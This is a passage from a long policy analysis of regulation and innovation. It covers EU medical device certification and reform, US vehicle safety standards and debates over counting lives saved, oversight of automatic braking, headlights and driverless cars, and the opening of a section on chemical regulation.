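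The survey may exaggerate the problem because participation was voluntary and the industry wants lighter rules. It could also understate the problem, since firms that gave up on certification would not appear. The figures cover waits under the new regulation only, so they do not show how much longer firms waited than under the old directive.

The evidence on lost products is weaker still. Azamatov and colleagues report that some manufacturers withdrew older, low-margin devices because recertifying them was unprofitable, and that firms said in surveys that they were moving first launches out of the EU. The Commission also surveys notified bodies and companies about availability but publishes only totals, so readers cannot use the results to link a particular device's disappearance to its certification. Firms may also blame regulation for dropping products they would have dropped anyway.

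Sales of implants and diagnostic tests, which need the most evidence, are growing at about 4 to 8 percent a year, compared with 15 to 20 percent for digital health products and wearables, which need the least. But implants are a mature business and wearables a young one, so the gap might exist under any rules. Azamatov and colleagues once argued that the most heavily regulated products grew fastest, but withdrew the claim after checking it against these figures.

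One economic model estimates that if the EU extended patents on Class III devices by three years, to make up for time lost in certification, development aimed at Europe would rise by 13.5 percent. The estimate falls to 5.6 percent when the model also includes the United States. This suggests that delay discourages some development, but the model simulates the response to a longer patent and does not measure the effect of the regulation itself.

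### Whether patients became safer

The regulation's main purpose was to protect patients, but the evidence is thinnest on whether it has. Azamatov and colleagues screened about 2,000 records, kept 93, and concluded that the research is strongest on what the rules require and weakest on what happened to health systems and patients. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules*, the EU's own review of 2024 and 2025 did find that the regulations had improved safety and performance, but also that compliance costs were high and often disproportionate.

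Comparing the number of injuries before and after the regulation would be hard. Registration in EUDAMED became compulsory only in May 2026, nine years after the EU adopted the regulation, so there was no public record of which devices were on sale in the years that matter most. The number of injuries would also fall if the regulation had only taken devices off the market, without making the remaining ones safer.

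Since 2026, EU countries have also been able to assess jointly whether certain high-risk devices work better than existing treatments. In October the Commission chose the first two devices for assessment, both heart valve systems. The assessments inform each country's own decisions on payment, but do not determine whether a firm may sell the device.

### The reform

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying both regulations. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, attributes the proposal to unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients. It would set legal deadlines for certification and create a faster route for breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions, while leaving the basic safety requirements unchanged. The Commission estimates that the changes would save €3.3 billion a year,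 including €2.4 billion in administrative costs (EU Reporter, *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules*, 2025). It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that it was only simplifying the rules and saw no workable alternative.

As of October 2026 the proposal was not yet law because the Parliament and the member states still had to agree on it. The Commission had included an exemption for medical devices from most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but the amendments the EU approved in June 2026 kept devices that use AI under both the AI Act and the medical device rules. Makers of these devices have until August 2028 to comply with the AI Act's requirements.

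Notified bodies will face deadlines whatever happens to the proposal. From February 2027, a separate measure gives them 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the firm's quality system, 90 days to assess the technical documents and 20 days to issue the certificate, a total of 260 days. However, the clock can stop a limited number of times in each phase, and setting deadlines does not add staff. The measure takes effect just as the last older devices have to be recertified.

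From January 2028, notified bodies must publish how long certification takes, what it costs and how often they meet the deadlines. Researchers will then no longer have to rely on the industry's survey to measure the delay.

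## US car safety standards since 1968

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the first of which took effect in 1968. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards and can sell a new model in the United States without a regulator's approval. A national database has covered every fatal crash since 1975, so researchers have a nearly complete count of deaths, which they lack for medical devices. They still disagree about how many more people would have died without the standards.

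### Tests and fixed designs

Most of the standards require cars to pass a test. A car's side doors must resist a crushing force, for example, and since the 1990s cars have had to protect a dummy in a simulated side collision. Engineers can meet the collision requirement by stiffening the structure, adding padding or fitting air bags. Other standards limit how much fuel may leak after a crash or how far a roof may cave in.

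A few requirements specify the design itself. For example, heavy trailers must carry red-and-white reflective tape so that drivers can see them in the dark. Other standards combine design requirements with performance tests. The standard for electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, requires the car to pass a swerving test. According to NHTSA (2007), it also requires a warning light with specified symbols or text.

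A test can leave less freedom than it seems to, as the 2007 limit on engine exhaust did. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) quote an American court's remark that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule requiring lights. They reply that infrared equipment might one day be cheaper than lights.

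### How NHTSA counts lives saved

NHTSA cannot observe the people a device saved, because they do not appear in the records of fatal crashes. It estimates their number from the people who died anyway. Suppose a device cuts the risk of death by a fraction e, and N people died in cars that had it. Without the device, N ÷ (1 − e) people would have died, so the number of lives saved is:

N ÷ (1 − e) − N = N × e ÷ (1 − e)

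A common estimate of e for seat belts is 0.45. If 1,000 people died while wearing belts, the belts saved about 818 others:

1,000 × 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 818

NHTSA usually estimates e by comparing crashes of vehicles built just before and just after a model gained the device. Some evaluations use double-pair comparison, which relies on cars carrying two people. Researchers can compare, for example, how often belted drivers and their unbelted passengers died in the same crashes.

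Modern cars have many safety devices, so the calculation removes them one at a time, starting with the newest. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) applied this method to every year from 1960 to 2012. A simplified example from the same research starts with 381 belted drivers who died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns.

| Cars as equipped | Deaths | Lives saved by the device removed |
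|---|---|---|
| With all three devices | 381 | |
| Without air bags (e = 0.253) | 510 | 129 |
| Also without belts (e = 0.42) | 879 | 369 |
| Also without the steering columns (e = 0.121) | 1,000 | 121 |

Removing the devices in a different order would change each one's share but not the total of 619. For example, Kahane estimates that belts saved 15,485 people in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure is 12,174. The official figure is an estimate of how many more people would have died if no one had worn belts in the cars then on the road. For his figure, Kahane also assumes that those cars lacked their newer safety devices.

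Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 (54 percent), followed by the steering columns with 79,989, frontal air bags with 42,856 and stronger door locks with 42,135. The model includes only devices with a statistically significant effect on deaths. It leaves out antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking, because they prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact*.

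Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, extended the count to 2019 and added costs. They estimate that safety technologies prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Over those years Americans paid about $1 trillion, in 2019 dollars, for the equipment and for the extra fuel needed to carry its weight. The average new car in 2019 had $2,428 of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965.

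The benefits came to $17.3 trillion, mostly from the value people place on longer and healthier lives. They were $3.7 trillion if one counts only avoided economic losses, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged cars. Even by this measure, the costs would exceed the benefits only if more than 70 percent of the estimated benefits were not real.

### What else made driving safer

Americans drove four times as many miles in 2012 as in 1960, yet fewer people died in cars and light trucks (which include pickups, vans and SUVs). Deaths fell from 28,183 to 21,696, and the rate per mile fell by 81 percent. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology and belt use together cut the risk by 56 percent. If the 1960 rate is set at 100, that reduction would have brought it down to 44, but the actual rate fell to 19, so other changes must have more than halved the remaining risk. Kahane's model excludes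 safer roads, campaigns against drunk driving and better emergency care.

The death rate alone does not show when the standards began. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average decline at 3 percent a year between 1920 and 2010, and the 81 percent fall from 1960 to 2012 also works out at about 3 percent a year. The standards may still have reduced deaths, because earlier sources of improvement may have been running out. A simple comparison of the rate before and after 1968 cannot settle whether they did.

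Progress stalled after 2010 and has since resumed. The rate for all road deaths was 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023 and 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.10 for 2025, the second-lowest rate on record.

### Credit for the rules

NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credited the standards with preventing all 860,000 deaths. Simons and colleagues, whose research it announced, credit the standards with preventing 552,174 of them, or 64 percent, and attribute the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily.

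To divide the credit, they take the share of new vehicles that already had a device when NHTSA formally proposed to require it. They count that share as voluntary in every later year and credit the rule with the rest. Suppose 30 percent of new cars had a device at the time of the proposal, 50 percent had it a year later, and all had it the year after that. The rule gets credit for 20 percent of new cars in the first year after the proposal and 70 percent from the second year on.

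This method assumes that without the proposal no more manufacturers would have adopted the device. Simons and colleagues defend the cut-off by arguing that a proposal is a strong signal and that manufacturers start to comply before the deadline. But a device that was already spreading would probably have kept spreading, so the method tends to give the rules too much credit. It could also give them too little, because it counts all early versions as meeting the eventual standard when some may not have.

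Seat belts raise a different problem, because they protect only the people who wear them. Fewer than 15 percent of people wore belts in 1983, although cars had been fitted with them for years. States then began to require belt use, and by 2007 it had passed 80 percent. The number of lives saved by all safety technologies rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, and Kahane attributes this increase to the state laws. The increase required both the equipment standard and the laws, but the published totals count these as lives saved by the equipment.

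### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control uses a computer to brake individual wheels when a car starts to spin or slide off course. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2006) proposed to require the system and estimated that it would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for SUVs. NHTSA adopted the rule in April 2007 and phased it in from the 2009 model year.

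| Model year | Share of new vehicles with stability control |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 12.5% of cars, 16.8% of light trucks |
| 2006 | About 29% of all light vehicles |
| 2007 | 20.2% of cars, 49.4% of light trucks |
| 2011 (manufacturers' plans before the final rule) | 71% of all light vehicles |
| 2012 (rule fully in force) | 100% of all light vehicles |

In the final rule, NHTSA used manufacturers' plans to install stability control as its estimate of what would happen without a mandate. It expected the system to prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths a year once every vehicle had it, but attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of those prevented deaths to the rule. That share, 26 to 29 percent, is close to the 29 percent of new vehicles that would have lacked the system without the rule.

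By the method of Simons and colleagues, the mandate accounts for stability control in 64 percent of new vehicles, compared with 29 percent by the other method. The proposal appeared in September 2006, when 2007 models were already in production, so the voluntary share is held at its 2007 level, about 36 percent of new vehicles weighted by sales. The remaining 64 percent is attributed to the rule.

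The smaller figure is easier to defend. The share of light trucks with stability control had nearly tripled in the three years before 2007, so adoption would probably have continued without the mandate. Even the smaller figure may be too high in the long run, since manufacturers could have gone past 71 percent after 2011. It may also be too low, because NHTSA had published an evaluation of the technology in 2004 and some manufacturers may have made their plans in expectation of a rule. The mandate's clearest effect was to bring the system sooner to vehicles whose makers had not planned to include it.

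The forecast of lives saved has proved fairly accurate. In 2012, when about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had stability control, it saved an estimated 1,362 people. Scaling that up to the whole fleet gives about 6,500 a year, which is within the predicted range. The true full-fleet figure is probably somewhat lower, because people tend to drive newer vehicles more, so vehicles with the system covered more than a fifth of the miles.

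### Peltzman's objection

All these estimates assume that people would have driven the same way without the safety equipment. Kahane calls the result "a hypothetical estimate" and accepts that, if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits. The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more serious objection in the 1970s, arguing that if belts make crashes less dangerous, drivers have less reason to avoid them and may go faster or follow other cars more closely.

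Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, compared actual deaths with an estimate of deaths without the federal rules, and concluded that drivers had taken more risks since the rules began. In a later interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalled finding that the rules had caused more accidents but made each one less harmful, so the number of drivers killed did not change. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, instead described Peltzman as finding that the rules saved people inside cars but that more people outside them died.

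Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an earlier version of this idea, an argument from about 1939 that better brakes would not make driving safer because drivers would get used to them and leave themselves no more room than before.

If seat belts cut the risk of death in a serious crash by 45 percent, belted drivers would have to take enough extra risks to have about 82 percent more serious crashes before the benefit disappeared. Suppose drivers without belts have 1,000 serious crashes, and 100 of them die. With belts, 55 would die. If belted drivers took more risks and had 1,100 crashes, about 60 would die, so the belts would still save about 40 lives. Deaths would return to 100 only if crashes rose to about 1,818. The increase needed is e ÷ (1 − e), where e is the reduction in the risk of death. NHTSA uses the same fraction to count lives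 saved.

A smaller rise in crashes would cancel the benefit of belts if the extra crashes happened at higher speeds, and any rise would harm pedestrians. Still, it is hard to believe that belts made drivers nearly twice as likely to crash. But for a device that cuts the risk of death in a crash by only 10 percent, an 11 percent rise in crashes would cancel the benefit.

### Evidence from roads and racetracks

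Other economists soon repeated Peltzman's analysis. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking but concluded that the protection from safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of extra risk-taking.

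Most later tests found some offsetting behavior by drivers, according to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006). But most of those tests used totals for countries, states or cities, which cannot show who bought the safer cars. If careful drivers buy them first, a safety device will seem to prevent crashes that those drivers would have avoided anyway.

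Winston and colleagues therefore followed individuals, matching survey answers from 1,307 drivers in Washington State to accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 of the drivers changed to a car with an air bag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these devices. After accounting for this, they found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving faster.

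The data do not strongly support that conclusion. The original sample contained 614 accidents with only property damage, 16 with a possible injury and 16 with a definite injury or death. NHTSA's engineers had predicted that air bags would reduce injuries by 20 percent, or about three injuries in a group of 16, and a study this small could easily miss that. Air bags do not prevent collisions, so if drivers with air bags had taken more risks, they should have had more collisions, but the study found no significant increase. The researchers also did not observe anyone's speed.

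Racing gives clearer evidence that some drivers take more risks when they are better protected. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, so safety changes between 1963 and 1973 did not change the number of casualties on average. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock car series. After NASCAR made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint, serious injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose. Racing drivers win by taking risks, so ordinary drivers probably respond less.

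Drivers' response may also depend on whether they notice the device. Econlib cites research in which drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely. By contrast, NHTSA notes that drivers often do not know that stability control has intervened. Drivers who are unaware of a device have little reason to drive faster because of it.

Peltzman's prediction about pedestrians is harder to test. Of the 613,501 people Kahane estimated were saved, only 2,935 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so the standards have mainly protected people inside vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* reported that crashes killing or injuring pedestrians and cyclists had reached a 30-year high, but this came decades after the first standards and could have many other causes.

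### Where the dispute stands

Two members of the Washington State team have since criticised the whole field, including NHTSA's methods. Maheshri and Winston point out that the chance of dying on the road has two parts:

chance of death = chance of a crash × chance of death in that crash

Research based on police reports covers only people who crashed, so it can measure only how belts affect people once a crash happens. If belts change how people drive, or if careful people are more likely to wear them, such research will give the wrong answer about lives saved. Comparing two people in the same car does not solve this, because the belt may still have changed how the driver behaved.

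The count of lives saved is sensitive to this kind of error. If belts actually cut the risk of death by 30 percent instead of 45, then 1,000 deaths among belt wearers would imply 429 lives saved, not 818. Maheshri and Winston argue that the usual 45 percent is too high, and that other approaches give substantially smaller estimates. Their argument matters most for belts, because people choose whether to wear them and because belts account for over half of Kahane's total. It matters less for energy-absorbing steering columns, which came with the car and few drivers would have noticed.

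Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but stands by the theory, and says critics dispute only how large drivers' response is. The evidence favours a partial response, and it looks very unlikely that drivers cancelled out all the benefits. NHTSA's totals are therefore probably too high as estimates of what the equipment achieved, and even more so as estimates of what the rules achieved.

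### Effects on innovation

Researchers have studied the standards' effect on invention much less than their effect on deaths. As with the GDPR, there is no good control group, because the standards apply to every company that sells cars in the United States.

Most of the literature is argument. Montgomery and colleagues, writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, make the usual case that rules based on tests leave more room for innovation than rules that fix a design, but they also describe how a test can become rigid. Federal limits on engine exhaust have gained so many testing rules that manufacturers employ teams of engineers to understand them. Montgomery and colleagues also cite Vinsel's 2015 review of car standards and technical change, which warns against targets that are too strict or too narrow when regulators are trying to force companies to invent something new.

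The dates when devices appeared provide some indirect evidence of how the standards affected innovation. Air bags were becoming more common several years before the government required them in 1998 models. Curtain air bags that open in a rollover were on sale from 2002, but the related standard began to take effect only with 2014 models. Manufacturers also added devices that tighten seat belts in a crash, which the standards did not require. In these cases the rules did not prevent companies from introducing new devices, and they mainly spread devices that some companies already sold.

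Companies might not have developed all this without government pressure. NHTSA was already estimating the benefits of air bags in the late 1970s, long before they were common. Since 1979 the agency has also published crash test results for new cars, which gives manufacturers a reason to do better than the legal minimum. Kahane counts improvements linked to these tests among the life-saving changes that companies made voluntarily.

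Standards can also remove designs from the market. During the 1970s manufacturers redesigned the "true hardtop", a car with no pillar between the front and rear side windows, and buyers lost that body style. Kahane associates the change with the roof-strength standard. Without the redesign, about 122 more people might have died in 2012.

Simons and colleagues note that early standards often covered equipment that many vehicles already had, while later ones took effect when the technology was much less widespread. The rules' share of lives saved each year rose to about 51 percent in 1986 and later settled at around 69 percent. Acting sooner can bring a device to more people, but it gives manufacturers less time to try rival designs before regulators decide what the rule should require.

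## Automatic braking, mirrors and driverless cars

Automatic emergency braking reached most new American cars without a federal standard. Its sensors detect a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes if the driver does not. NHTSA first accepted a promise from manufacturers to install it, and wrote a standard eight years later. The agency has had more trouble with technology that it did not foresee when it wrote its existing standards. Those standards delayed adaptive headlights, still require outside mirrors that cameras might replace, and were written on the assumption that every car has a human driver.

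### The promise to fit automatic brakes

In March 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make automatic braking standard on virtually all new cars by the year starting in September 2022, according to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016). NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, negotiated the promise with the manufacturers. Manufacturers faced no legal penalty for breaking it, but the two organisations published each company's progress.

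The promise set a low bar. According to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), the system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph at both speeds. A car tested at 25 mph could therefore pass even if it hit the target at 15 mph.

The table combines the yearly updates, including the first from NHTSA in 2017, NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* and IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020).

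| Year to August | New vehicles with automatic braking |
|---|---|
| 2017 (model year) | Standard on more than half of vehicles at 4 of the 20 companies |
| 2018 | About half of all vehicles from the 20 companies |
| 2019 | Over 95% at 4 companies |
| 2020 | Over 95% at 10 companies, under half at 5 |
| 2022 | 15 companies had met the promise; the other 5 were at 70% to 94% |
| 2023 | Over 95% at all 20 companies |

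The promise probably affected the slowest companies most. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche had automatic brakes on 70 to 75 percent of their cars in 2022 and on at least 96 percent a year later, when the deadline arrived. The effect on the others is harder to judge, because ten companies finished about three years early and might have done so without it. Consumer Reports, which tests products, also gave cars extra points for the system.

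The 2023 figures cover vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and may leave out those with manual gearboxes. Companies had until the year starting in September 2025 to include vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. In 2023 General Motors had the system on only 6 percent of its vehicles in that heavier group.

IIHS research found that systems combining a driver warning with automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by half. As with air bags, careful drivers may have bought the system first, so its true effect could be smaller. IIHS also forecast that the promise would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. The forecast is less certain than the crash research because it also depends on how fast automatic braking would have spread without the promise.

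### A standard that current cars struggle to meet

Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to write an automatic braking standard, and the agency issued it in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The standard covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds, and most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply.

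This is much harder than the 2016 test. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about six times as much room to stop from 62 mph as from 25 mph, and its sensors must recognise the danger much earlier. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, argued that the standard would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers without improving safety much. In November 2024 the agency clarified the rules for warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but refused the industry's other requests, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The alliance sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month at the government's request.

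On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on the danger of cars braking when nothing is there. It has relaxed other deadlines too. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that it eased new rules on seat belt reminders after manufacturers asked for more flexibility.

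Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer organisations and insurers, points out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But most of those cars only had to pass the low-speed test, so the figure does not show that they are close to meeting the new standard. The agency's test results do not prove that manufacturers need until 2031 either, since manufacturers still had almost three years before the original deadline to improve their systems.

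If the stronger system would save 360 lives over the lifetime of each year's new cars, delaying it by two years would mean about 720 more deaths, or fewer if some manufacturers met the standard early. The delay could still be justified. It is only a proposal, open to comment for 60 days after publication, so the 2029 deadline remains in force.

### Mirrors and cameras

The US standard for rear visibility requires an inside mirror and a driver's-side outside mirror. It sets a minimum field of view, as a performance standard would, but the driver must get that view from a mirror. Its mirror rules have hardly changed in decades, although since 2014 the standard has also required most new vehicles to have a backup camera.

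Tesla and other carmakers asked NHTSA in 2014 to let them replace mirrors with cameras and screens, and Daimler's truck business made a similar request in 2015. European rules have allowed the change since 2016. Eleven years after the first request, NHTSA was still collecting data on how drivers use the cameras (NHTSA, 2025). *FMCSA seeks input on using cameras in place of truck mirrors* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the FMCSA, which regulates trucking companies, asked for public comment on the idea in November 2026.

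The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, uses this case to argue that fixed rules prevent safer technology. Its *Transportation Safety Best Ensured by Performance Goals, Not Micromanaging* claims that cameras now give drivers a better rear view than mirrors, but that the rules do not let manufacturers replace mirrors with cameras.

The second claim is mostly right. Manufacturers may add cameras but may not remove the outside mirror on the driver's side. A car with suitable mirrors on both sides does not need an inside mirror to meet the field-of-view rule, so in 2016 the agency let General Motors sell a Cadillac with a camera display built into its inside mirror.

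The evidence for the first claim is weak. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 111, Rear Visibility* (2019) notes that both requests gave better fuel economy, not safety, as the main benefit and included no objective safety data. In 2016 the agency asked the carmakers and Tesla for more information but never received a complete reply.

In the agency's 2017 tests of a prototype on an Audi A4, the cameras worked in most conditions and gave a better picture than mirrors at dusk and dawn. But the screen was too bright at night, other cars' headlights smeared across the image, and raindrops blocked the lens. The head of Gentex, which makes such systems, said that 5 to 10 percent of drivers got motion sickness or had trouble judging depth.

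Nobody has shown that the delay caused deaths, and the cameras might have caused some crashes. European buyers had few cars with cameras to choose from either. By October 2019, manufacturers had sold only two such models anywhere, a Lexus in Japan and a Volkswagen limited to 250 cars. The clearest drawback of the American rule is the extra fuel that cars and trucks burn because mirrors create drag.

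### Adaptive headlights

Adaptive headlights dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver and keep the rest on high. The history of their approval is a better example of a rule that outlived its technology:

- **2006:** Europe allows them.
- **2013:** Toyota asks NHTSA to allow them.
- **2018:** The agency proposes to do so.
- **2021:** Congress orders it to allow them.
- **2022:** The agency issues the final rule, 16 years after Europe's and nine years after Toyota's request.

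The old standard had separate requirements for low and high beams, with minimum and maximum amounts of light at set points. An adaptive beam fits neither pattern. The Transportation Research Board classed the lighting rules as performance standards, and this one left engineers free to choose the bulb and the lens. It still blocked adaptive beams because it was written on the assumption that a headlight has two fixed beams.

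In Europe, an official drives the car before it goes on sale and judges the glare by eye. NHTSA could not copy this test because American manufacturers certify their own cars and the law requires objective standards. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022) explains that the agency therefore had to design track tests that measure glare. In 2016 Volkswagen asked for a temporary exemption to sell a limited number of cars with adaptive beams. The agency refused more than five years later, on the day it issued the final rule.

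The delay probably cost some lives, since drivers see further with adaptive beams and 29 percent of road deaths in 2014 happened in the dark on unlit roads. NHTSA decided that it could not estimate the benefit. Bullough (2014), in *Visual Performance and Safety Benefits of Adaptive Driving Beam Headlighting Systems*, predicted that adaptive beams would cut night crashes by 6.7 percent. Audi and several headlight makers paid for the work, which combined three findings:

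1. Drivers using a prototype reacted to objects 118 milliseconds faster than drivers using low beams.
2. Drivers facing the prototype reacted 73 milliseconds more slowly than drivers facing low beams.
3. At road junctions in Minnesota, each 0.1-point rise in a visibility score from street lighting had gone with a 7.2 percent fall in night crashes. One millisecond of reaction time is worth 0.00129 points.

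Bullough put the net gain at 0.09 points, but these figures give less:

(118 − 73) × 0.00129 ≈ 0.058 points, or a 4.2 percent fall in night crashes

The difference comes from the score for drivers facing low beams, which the report lists as 0.40 although its formula gives 0.44. Even the smaller estimate is uncertain, because streetlights at junctions may not affect crashes the way headlights do. It also applies only to cars that have the system. If one car in twenty had had adaptive beams by 2022, there would have been only about 0.2 percent fewer night crashes that year.

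Ordinary headlights improved greatly under the old standard. When IIHS began rating them in 2016, only one of more than 80 systems earned a good rating, compared with about 51 percent of those it tested on 2025 models. IIHS's *Headlight complaints abound, but glare-related crashes haven't increased* reports that cars with good visibility ratings have 23 percent fewer night crashes with pedestrians than cars with poor ones.

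The dispute continued after the 2022 rule. In December 2024 NHTSA (2024) rejected requests to change it. In October 2026 the head of the agency said in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards* that its standards still kept the latest lighting technology off the road. The agency will negotiate new standards with up to 18 representatives of industry, safety groups and researchers, a method it has not used for lighting in more than 25 years.

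### Permits, crash reports and recalls

The older standards test a car's equipment, not how well software drives it. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet them all. Governments have therefore supervised driverless cars mainly in other ways. States such as California require companies to hold permits, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and companies must recall vehicles with safety defects.

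On 11 November 2026 California used its power over permits to bar Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, from running driverless cars on freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo had begun to carry passengers on freeways, and several of its cars had entered a stretch closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

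A permit let the state act on a warning sign before anyone was hurt, and restrict the service on one kind of road without stopping it everywhere. Recalls can take longer to solve a problem. By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and one still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

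Waymo analyzed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars through June 2026 and found that they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

Human crash rates vary with the city, road type, time of day and weather, and police records miss many minor crashes, so researchers have to adjust for all of this. A company that runs its own comparison chooses the adjustments and has an interest in ones that favour its product. Outsiders cannot easily check the result from the federal crash reports, which do not give the miles driven. But a biased benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because human drivers' true crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate for the advantage to disappear.

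An independent study would still have other limits. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so Waymo's advantage is probably smaller over a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking.

The analysis also provides little evidence about deaths. At the 2024 national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three fatal crashes would be expected over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. An average over all roads can hide a problem on one type of road, and a count of crashes leaves out dangerous behaviour like that on the California freeway, where nobody was hit.

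### Rewriting standards that assume a driver

Some federal safety standards are obstacles to cars without manual controls, a problem that Waymo's cars can avoid. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* lists some of the obstacles. The braking standard requires the driver to work the main brakes with a foot control, another standard requires hand-operated controls, and the visibility standard requires mirrors even if nobody will use them.

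NHTSA is changing these standards one at a time. In March 2026 it proposed to drop the requirements for windscreen wipers and defrosters on vehicles without manual controls. In June it proposed separate braking rules for these vehicles, and later gave the public 30 more days to comment (NHTSA, 2026). Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported the June proposal as if the agency had already decided. In October the agency proposed further equipment rules, including cyan lights for self-driving vehicles. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suggests that some of these rules are tailored to Tesla, which has built a car without a steering wheel.

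The wiper and brake proposals would make it easier to sell such cars but include no test of how well the software drives. Regulators would still depend on permits, crash reports and recalls to judge that.

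## Chemical bans, registration and substitutes

Chemicals are harder to judge than cars. A regulator can crash a car and measure what happens to the dummy, but an illness caused by a chemical may appear decades after exposure. Firms have also put tens of thousands of substances on the market, most of them with little testing. American and European law long differed on who had to find out that a chemical was dangerous before the government could ban it.

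### Who has to show the danger

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the government. About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market untested. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only by showing an "unreasonable risk", and had to choose the least burdensome measure that would address that risk. To order tests, the agency generally needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and such evidence is hard to get without tests. Firms had to notify the agency before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first.

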